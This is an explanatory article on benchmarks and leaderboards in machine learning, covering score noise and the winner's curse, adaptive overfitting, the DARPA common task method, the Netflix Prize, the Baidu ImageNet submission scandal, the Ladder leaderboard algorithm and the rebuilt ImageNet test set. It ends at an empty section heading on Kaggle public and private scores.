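# State-of-the-art chasing and leaderboard-driven research in machine learning and AI safety

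## What a leaderboard is and how its scores can mislead

In machine learning, programs learn tasks from examples. Researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it beats older ones on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models or methods by benchmark score. Leaderboards exist for recognising photographs, answering exam questions, writing software and holding a conversation, and in recent years several groups have begun to rank AI models by safety as well. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus called benchmarks the rulers of AI in both senses of the word, because people measure models with them and they can dominate how the field behaves. Critics hold that this influence rewards small gains and tricks over understanding, while defenders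 credit it with most of the field's progress.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The program must name the digit in each image.

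Suppose a team wants to build such a digit reader and has many images labeled with the right answers. Most of them become the training set. The program predicts the digit in each image, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the next prediction closer. The team uses a smaller portion, the validation set, for decisions training does not make, such as how large the program should be. It trains several versions and keeps the one that does best on the validation images. The team uses the test set, say 10,000 images, only for scoring at the end. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) reviews this procedure, called the holdout method, and its alternatives.

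If the finished program names 9,000 of the 10,000 digits correctly, its benchmark score is 90% accuracy. The team uses this score to estimate how often the program would be right on new digits from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for a good estimate: the model must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

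Other teams can now run their own digit readers on the same 10,000 images and send in the results. The best score so far is called the state of the art, or SOTA. A claim of SOTA means only that the score is higher than every earlier entry's. Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the industry customarily prints the best result in bold, without necessarily testing whether the difference is statistically significant.

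Three more terms are common in arguments about this practice. Hill-climbing means changing a model repeatedly and keeping whatever raises the score. SOTA-chasing is research that aims mainly for a new best score and adds little lasting insight. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. MNIST has been saturated for some time, with accuracy of about 99.87%.

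### Higher scores without more ability

A score can rise for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with a better digit reader.

One is chance. A different 10,000 images would contain a few more or a few fewer illegible sevens, and the score would shift accordingly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, add more noise because they usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for such comparisons, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the scores of two different models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from which questions happen to be in the test. Miller calculates that if the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the score's variance by a third,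 and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Adaptive overfitting happens when a team uses earlier scores on a test set to choose its models and ends up fitting that test set's quirks. For example, a team might submit a program that reads digits and score 90.0% on a test set of 10,000 images. The team keeps a change that raises the score to 90.1%, then drops another that gives 89.9%. After two hundred rounds, some of the surviving changes are real improvements and others just happen to suit those 10,000 images, even though the program never trained on them. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) treat this as a design problem for anyone who runs a competition with repeated submissions.

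In theory, reusing a test set can make scores very inaccurate. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two situations with k models and n test items. If researchers fix all the models without looking at the test, the error in the scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If each model may depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can raise the error to the order of √(k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, leaving out constants, the error is about 3 percentage points in the first case and about 30 in the second. Researchers have mainly used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to test whether real research comes anywhere near the second case.

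Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. It takes carelessness with handwritten digits but is hard to avoid with language models, because they are trained on enormous crawls of the web, where many tests and their answers are posted. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, and that even material that only resembles the test can put a worse model ahead because it "crammed better for the test." He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

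The last reason is that a test may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property, or construct, it is said to measure. A program may score 99% on tidy single digits and fail on a scrawled envelope where the digits touch. Its score is accurate for tidy digits, but it doesn't establish that computers can read handwriting. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement supports a larger conclusion only together with extra assumptions, which somebody has to defend. A claim about a general task requires that the benchmark represent the task fairly and that the result hold up on other reasonable tests of it.

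A fresh set of images from the same source would expose luck, overfitting and leaked answers, because the inflated score would drop. Neither fresh images nor a test set a hundred times as large would fix a construct problem, in which the test doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure.

### How much of a lead is luck

The size of the chance component is easy to calculate. For a score that counts each item as right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy) is

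SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of test items. With p = 0.9 and n = 10,000 this gives √(0.09 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 89.4% to 90.6%.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage gets several of them wrong. On DROP, one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gives.

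Now suppose fifty teams enter digit readers that are all exactly 90% accurate, with independent errors. Each score is a draw from a bell curve centred on 90% with a standard error of 0.3 points, and the leaderboard puts the luckiest draw on top. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives the average height of the largest of fifty such draws above the centre as 2.249 standard errors, or about 0.7 points here. The winner therefore appears to be 90.7% accurate but is no better than anybody else. The lowest score is expected to fall equally far below 90%. The expected gap between best and worst is 4.498 standard errors (Cook, 2026, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*), or about 1.35 points, so the table would look like a real ranking.

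| Equally good models (true accuracy 90%) | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Its expected score on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 90.46% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 90.67% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.75% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 90.96% |

The bonus grows slowly with the number of entrants and quickly as the test shrinks. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023), the source of the figure for 1,000 models, finds that on a test of only 1,000 items the best of the same thousand models would appear to be 92.9% accurate. The title refers to an extreme case in which programs guess coin tosses. One such program has about a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right, but among 1,000 of them the chance that at least one does is 18%.

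This bias comes from reporting the highest of many scores as though it were an ordinary measurement, so it can arise without misconduct or anyone looking at the test data. It also hides real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø simulate a thousand models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. They then add a model with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, a significant improvement by the usual standard. The better model has only a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score among the other thousand.

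They also examine a 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, in which 3,558 teams classified 13,840 synthetic cases by obesity risk. The winning score was 91.16%, and the scores of 921 teams fell within a 95% interval around it. They estimate the best entrant's true accuracy at 90.5%, though nobody knows the real figure.

### Why two models need a paired comparison

The errors of fifty models on a real leaderboard would not be independent, though assuming that they are simplifies the arithmetic. All the models are tested on the same images, and most will misread a seven that looks like a one. Teams also borrow designs and training data from each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, a pair of models was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. For models of the same accuracy with independent errors, the figure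 would have been 62%.

The winner's bonus is smaller when the scores are correlated, because an easy batch of images raises all fifty scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the expected bonus in the example falls from 0.67 points to 0.48.

Testing models on the same images also changes how to judge the gap between their scores, because the models share the luck of the draw. Treating the scores as separate measurements counts that luck twice, as if each model had faced its own batch of images. Suppose an older digit reader scores 90.0% and a newer one 90.7%, each with a standard error of 0.3 points. Combining the errors as if the scores were separate gives √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 points, so the lead appears to be about 1.7 standard errors, short of the conventional 1.96.

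A paired comparison goes through the test image by image. Images that both models read correctly, or that both misread, say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose there are 900 of them, and the newer model is right on 485 and the older on 415. If the models were equally good, those 900 should divide like coin tosses, and the difference between the two counts would typically be about √900 = 30. The actual difference is 70, or 2.3 times as much, so the lead passes the test that it failed before. In general,

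SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the individual items. In the example r is close to 0.5 and the standard error of the gap falls to 0.30 points. Miller calls the improvement "free", since it takes no new test items, only the item-by-item results that most leaderboards leave out.

The formula implies that the uncertainty of a gap depends on which two models are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a single error bar for each model on a leaderboard therefore cannot, in general, work for every comparison. Single error bars are still better than none, and Miller credits Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, with making them popular.

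A paired comparison does not correct for choosing the best of many attempts. If the newer model is the best of fifty attempts, none of them truly better than the older model, it would still lead by about 0.48 points on average, or 1.6 standard errors of the gap. A lead of 2.3 standard errors is then much weaker evidence than it looks, and researchers should correct for the fifty attempts or test again on new images.

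### What competition does to a measure

The errors described so far are mostly innocent, but a public ranking also gives people reasons to raise their scores. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more generally: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. While few people care about a digit test, a high score most likely means that the model reads digits well. Once jobs and funding depend on the score, people will look for other ways to raise it, and some will find them. A popular leaderboard also attracts more entrants, which increases the role of luck in the top score. Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, so it can't be used to predict how far or how fast a particular benchmark will become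 less reliable.

Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, use a wider sociological concept, reactivity, to mean that people change what they do because somebody is evaluating or measuring them. They studied news media rankings of American law schools and traced reactivity to two mechanisms. First, a ranking can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because applicants and employers treat a school according to its rank and the school comes to match it. The second mechanism is commensuration, which turns different qualities into amounts of a single quantity, so that schools with quite different purposes are ranked on one scale.

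Both have counterparts in machine learning. Researchers imitate the model at the top of a table, so the next generation of models inherits its design whether or not its lead was real. A table that counts only accuracy gives a digit reader no credit for learning from very few examples or for signalling when its answer is uncertain. Reactivity can occur even when the measure is sound. A flawless test of digit reading could still draw hundreds of researchers away from a more important problem that nobody ranks. A funder who wants progress on a neglected problem can also publish a leaderboard for it in the hope of drawing researchers to it.

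In his essay, Hardt lists the standard complaints, including narrow goals, gaming and results that fail to carry over to the real world, and grants that all of them are true. But he notes that the field advanced anyway, mainly through this kind of competition, and that nobody predicted this from any scientific principle. The history of the practice therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the gains are real, meaning that a model with a higher score is better at the task. The second is whether the competition directs research towards problems and methods that would deserve the effort without a leaderboard.

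## How shared tests came to organise the field, 1950s to 2012

Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each tested its method on characters it had collected itself, so nobody could tell whose method was best. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarks with Highleyman and Kamentsky, two Bell Labs researchers who set out to fix this. They built a scanner that recorded handwritten symbols on punched cards, and collected 1,800 characters by having fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits.

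Existing methods performed poorly on the new data. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their program recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt the program, ran it on their own cards and got 19.6%. Messier handwriting or the rebuilding may have caused some of the drop, but without common data nobody would have noticed it. Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that they were incomplete and could serve only as a temporary standard.

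Bledsoe then trained his method on the characters of forty writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which Orr and Kang think is the first recorded split into training and test data. Because he divided the cards by writer, the score measured how well the program read handwriting from people it had not been trained on. The score was also very imprecise, because the ten writers supplied only 360 characters, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of at least 2.6 percentage points.

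### Why funders wanted a score

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was the main American funder of AI research, and for decades it gave out money largely on trust. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a policy of funding people rather than projects, which brought a few elite universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work. Researchers had an understanding not to embarrass each other in front of a manager, so managers watched the audience at presentations for signs of boredom or confusion.

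Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter saying that it attracted funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. He accused the field of using deceit and glamour to sell to "suckers". Apart from one DARPA effort between 1972 and 1975, funders largely avoided computational work on language until 1986.

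In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed that researchers compete for a grant on a test they had not seen. His colleague Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls evaluation a "glamour-and-deceit-proof" idea and argues that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

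Speech research was already short of interest and money before the 1987 contest, and that shortage was the reason for the contest. Quanta Magazine reverses the order, saying the contest's results helped bring on an "AI winter", a long shortage of interest and money. The results may have had that effect on other areas of AI.

### The common task method

DARPA's name for the arrangement was the Common Task Framework. For speech recognition it worked roughly as follows.

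1. The funder chooses a task and defines it in detail, for example transcribing recorded sentences.
2. Every team receives the same training data, here recordings with correct transcripts.
3. The organisers announce the metric in advance. In the early speech contests it was the share of words a system got right.
4. When the systems are ready, the organisers release new recordings but keep the transcripts to themselves.
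5. A neutral body compares each system's output with the hidden transcripts. DARPA gave this job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.
6. The teams see the scores and explain their methods to each other.

When all teams use the same training data, none can owe its lead to a better private collection of recordings. A metric fixed in advance stops teams from choosing whichever measure favours their system, and hidden transcripts prevent them from training on the answers. New recordings for each round limit adaptive overfitting, since teams cannot spend months adjusting their systems to them.

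The 1987 contest was between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow each other and which words they belong to. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, which might have been luck, but the statistical approach won decisively the following year, when five more teams took part. These results settled a dispute that years of argument had left open, even though the metric was crude and penalised a system as much for missing "the" as for missing "not".

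Researchers did not welcome the evaluations at first, and one complained that it was like being in first grade again. But laboratories soon began to score their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, an early form of hill-climbing, and some joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started a similar annual conference for text search. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened that year to supply shared data. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a shortage of such data was holding research back. Sparck Jones, an early sceptic, noted in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) that people credited the DARPA evaluations with large gains, but that these laboratory tests made very strong assumptions.

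Outside DARPA's programmes, a looser version of the method spread. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces it to the late 1980s, when David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online in what became the UCI machine learning repository. Bell Labs released MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 1993. Anyone could download these datasets, including the test items and answers. There was no neutral scorer, and teams marked their own work as often as they liked. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt remarks that researchers put the test set on the internet, although statistical theory called for locking it in a vault.

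### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, brought back the hidden test on a much larger scale. It offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Orr and Kang report that Netflix released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and set 3 million aside for scoring. Netflix published scores on one part of the reserved ratings on a public leaderboard and kept the other part private so that nobody could tailor a model to it. About 40,000 teams formed to compete.

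The metric was root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance in stars between the predicted rating and the real one. Cinematch had an error of about 0.95, and the prize required about 0.86. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team led by AT&T researchers, passed that mark in June 2009 and went on to win. Its entry used a neural network to combine 104 algorithms.

Blending helps because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel when somebody averages the predictions. Suppose that k models are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The squared error of their average is then

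r + (1 − r) / k

times that of a single model. If r is 0.8, a blend of ten models reduces the typical error by 9.4%, and a blend of 104 reduces it by 10.4%. The last 94 models gain one percentage point. These are invented figures and the real blend was cleverer than an average, but they show why a contest with a fixed threshold favours enormous blends. A team one point short of a million dollars will gladly add another ninety models, while a company would have to run and maintain all of them.

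Netflix never put the winning blend into service, though it did use two algorithms from the entry that won an interim prize in 2007. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, later explained that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. Netflix's business had also changed. It launched streaming in 2007 and could soon record what people started, paused and finished, which mattered more to it than their star ratings.

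The Netflix Prize was an early warning that a better score may not mean a more useful system. The winner did predict better on the private ratings, but the metric ignored engineering effort, and by 2009 it measured something Netflix no longer cared much about. Contests of this kind flourished anyway. By December 2023, Kaggle, now part of Google, had hosted over 600 machine learning competitions. One of them, on detecting essays written by language models, had drawn 2,516 teams and more than 38,900 entries, or about fifteen per team.

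### The case for shared tests

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who once headed linguistics research at Bell Labs, has defended the method for years. In the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), he grants that it began as insurance against fraud, but argues that its greater benefits, faster communication among researchers and easier entry for newcomers, came as a surprise. He also offers the experience as a useful but partial model for reproducible science, especially for publishing data. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, credits the method with three decades of steady improvement. Slides for a University of Pennsylvania (2020) linguistics course describe most biomedical and psychological research practice as 20 to 30 years behind the times, in ways that seriously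 harm research.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho extends the argument. He names three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and holding open challenges with an agreed metric. In a field with all three practices, a researcher can download a rival's work, reproduce the result, change one part and see at once whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and argues that it explains the speed of recent progress in machine learning better than any special property of AI.

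Shared tests can also overcome prejudice against a method. Many researchers once looked down on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, much as linguists had looked down on hidden Markov models. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on the ImageNet benchmark. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without benchmarks such as ImageNet.

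This is the strongest part of the case, because in both episodes a method won on evidence that its opponents had agreed to accept. The claim about steady improvement is weaker. Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s, but until the 1980s computers were too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train them well. Faster machines and more data would have raised scores under almost any system of evaluation, and there is no comparable field without benchmarks to show how much of the improvement came from benchmarks.

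### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson agree that benchmarking rescued the field but object to what came afterwards. They base their objection on 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They argue that other sciences weigh a result by several standards at once, such as whether it explains something and how simple it is, while benchmarking put predictive accuracy above the rest. When a researcher's standing depends on the best score, the safest project is to slightly improve the current best model. After 2012 the surest improvement was a larger network trained on more data, which large technology companies could best afford. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with a handful of dominant organisations, a narrow research path and a single standard of success. Such a community is productive but has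 few alternatives if its approach stops working.

Koch and Peterson's count of papers is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while those on rival methods stayed level. Koch and Peterson treat the level count as a decline because the field was growing fast. That is fair as a description of the rival methods' share of publications, but the counts would look the same if newcomers had compared the methods on their merits and picked the best one.

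Koch and Peterson's own history also complicates the claim. Benchmarks had dominated for about 25 years before 2012, yet decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of success during that time. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to the remaining influence of theory and peer review, and to scarce computing power, which kept the methods close in accuracy. Producing a monoculture took both benchmarking and a method that kept improving as companies spent more on it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same years, calls this combination a "symbiosis", because benchmarks reward accuracy and deep learning is so opaque that researchers find it hard to judge by anything else.

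People in the field disagree about whether the narrowing was a loss. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech. Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, replied that preferring weaker methods because they come with a theory is like looking for lost car keys under the street light. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than ordinary science, and they concede that this one has brought AI closer to its founders' ambitions. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas above marginal gains on a leaderboard.

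### Counting datasets and stated values

Two studies quantified parts of this argument. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue, to examine which datasets researchers worked with between 2015 and 2020. Their main sample covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each task, they measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

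By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would reach that value if researchers used them 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. Adjusted for task size and age, the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. Across the catalogue, more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses were of datasets from twelve institutions.

The study also found that researchers keep building datasets for their own tasks, but many then test on better-known ones borrowed from elsewhere.

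| Type of task | Papers using datasets borrowed from other tasks (median) | Datasets in use that were made for the task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy, because a benchmark is only useful if many people report results on it. They suggest that twelve institutions with this much influence over the tests could steer the field's agenda, but say that evidence for this is beyond the scope of their study. They also could not show from their data that benchmarking caused the turn to deep learning, which was already under way by 2015.

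For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked over 3,500 sentences for the qualities they presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. About 68% of papers did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention any possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

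The reasons papers gave for valuing efficiency support Koch and Peterson fairly well. Of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. They usually valued efficient methods because they could be scaled up.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is limited. They deliberately chose famous papers, so the percentages do not describe ordinary ones. The annotators also had to use judgement, and their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). A larger difficulty is that authors write to please reviewers, many of whom expect a best score, so a sentence about performance may reflect reviewers' expectations more than the authors' reasons for doing the work. The study's design also does not separate the effect of benchmarks from that of company funding, which grew over the same years. *Automatic Detection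 of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) automates this kind of reading for many more papers, but leaves the link between values and funding to future work.

Testing whether benchmarks narrowed the range of methods would require comparing research areas that adopted them at different times or to different degrees, with a record of how many methods survived in each. The table allows a rough comparison. Language researchers mostly built and used their own datasets, and the concentration of their work on a few datasets rose less than in other areas, if it rose at all. Yet they too converged on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A growing dependence on a few borrowed datasets is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the choice of methods narrowed in language research.

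## ImageNet and the question of overfitting, 2010 to 2024

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. From 2010 to 2017 its makers ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The best-known task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The organisers took the photographs from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm what each showed. They released over a million training images and published the answers for a validation set of 50,000 more. They kept the answers to a separate test set on their own server, much as NIST had done in the speech contests.

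The usual metric was top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the program's five guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network from the University of Toronto, reached a top-5 accuracy of about 85%, while the runner-up reached about 74%. Quanta Magazine dates the "deep learning revolution" from this result. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports top-5 accuracies of 89% for the 2013 winner, 93% for the 2014 winner and 96% for the best model of 2018. Large companies soon began competing too. *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), a researcher's blog post, describes them lowering the error rate in turn and redirecting their investment towards deep learning.

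### The Baidu submissions

The test server limited each entrant to two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organisers of ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the team's submissions came within five days in March.

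The organisers explained that extra submissions help in two ways. A team can submit many nearly identical models and report the luckiest, and it can use the test scores to decide what to work on next. The test set had 100,000 images, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*. If 200 entries were all 95% accurate with independent errors, the best would appear about 0.19 points better than it was. The gain from luck would have been smaller in practice because one team's entries resemble each other, but the leading companies' results that spring were only a few tenths of a point apart.

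Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a mistake but defended the team's reading of the rules. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes his argument that the limit applied to each person and that the team's paper had five authors. Even under that reading, the combined limit of ten submissions a week would not have covered 40 in five days. Baidu's review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* identified him as Wu. The organisers asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months.

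### How scores give away the answers

Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so a team that collects enough scores can work out some of the answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no skill at the task. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each list kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random lists, the vote should score about 58% on the test but still only about 50% on new data.

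Hill-climbing on a test set can collect accidental advantages in a similar way, so the possible error is much larger than for models fixed in advance. For k fixed models and n test items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The bound includes the factor k because each extra model adds another chance of an unlucky score. The exponential term shrinks so quickly as ε grows that a slightly larger ε makes up for many more models. With 5,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that no score is off by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

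The guarantee fails if a team chooses its models after seeing earlier scores. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, and the team might respond to each with a different second model. Each second model can also receive n + 1 scores, each of which might lead to a different third model, and so on. Mania and colleagues count up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models that the team might submit in k rounds. The inequality has to cover all of them, so this number replaces k. Its logarithm is roughly k log n, so the possible error grows with √k instead of √(log k). For 5,000 models and 50,000 images, √(k / n) is about 32 percentage points, leaving out constants.

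These numbers are realistic for ImageNet. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 images and had probably made thousands of further checks while tuning their models. Most papers used the validation set, whose labels were public, so the weekly limit did not apply to them.

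### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, then handles each submission as follows.

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the team's best published error rate.
3. If the new error rate is lower by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the team's new best.
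4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Suppose a team's published error rate is 10%. If the team submits a model with an error rate of 9.6%, or even 30%, the leaderboard still shows 10%. If it submits one with an error rate of 8.8%, the leaderboard shows 9%. The team cannot accumulate small accidental gains because it never sees them.

The proof counts the possible histories of published scores. With steps of one percentage point, the published error rate can fall only about a hundred times, however often the team submits. A list of when those falls occurred and the new values describes the whole history. The number of histories therefore grows far more slowly than (n + 1)^(k−1), and the inequality for fixed models can cover every model that might appear in them. With a well-chosen step size, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). This error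 hardly grows with the number of submissions, but halving it takes about eight times as many test items, compared with four times for fixed models.

The guarantee covers only a team's best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. Guaranteeing an accurate score for every submission is much harder, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can do it once the number of submissions greatly exceeds n².

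A second version of the Ladder sets its own step size, publishing a score only if it improves on the previous best by more than one standard error in a paired comparison. Blum and Hardt ran the random-guess attack on 4,000 hidden answers against this version and against Kaggle's usual leaderboard, which reported every score to five decimal places. The attack strongly inflated the Kaggle score but had little effect on the Ladder score. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the two methods gave nearly the same ranking. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay showed only that the Ladder did no harm there.

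Later work found weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so maintaining the same guarantee against a team with 30 accounts would take 30 times as much data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting on small test sets. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack and an algorithm that resists it better.

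### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues tested for overfitting by building a new ImageNet test set that no model could have adapted to. They collected Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as before. At least ten workers judged whether each image belonged to its category. Recht and colleagues then chose 10,000 images that workers had accepted about as often as the original ones. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

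Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. A sample of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop.

Adaptive overfitting could have caused such a drop, but it should have hurt later models most, because researchers designed them after more rounds of scores on the old images. The opposite happened. AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best model lost 10.7. Across all the ImageNet models, a straight line fits the results well:

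new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that led another by ten points on the old images therefore led it by about eleven on the new ones. The ranking barely changed, although the top model fell to third place among models with similar scores.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. To test this, they built two more sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, using stricter rules for accepting images.

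| Rule for choosing new images | Average share of workers accepting an image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Ten most accepted in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the whole range among neural networks released after AlexNet. The matching may have been too lenient, since ten workers' judgments give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. The experiment also can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score on new images by the same number of points, but it does rule out the more serious possibility that years of higher scores reflected no improvement beyond the original images.

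### Public and private scores on Kaggle

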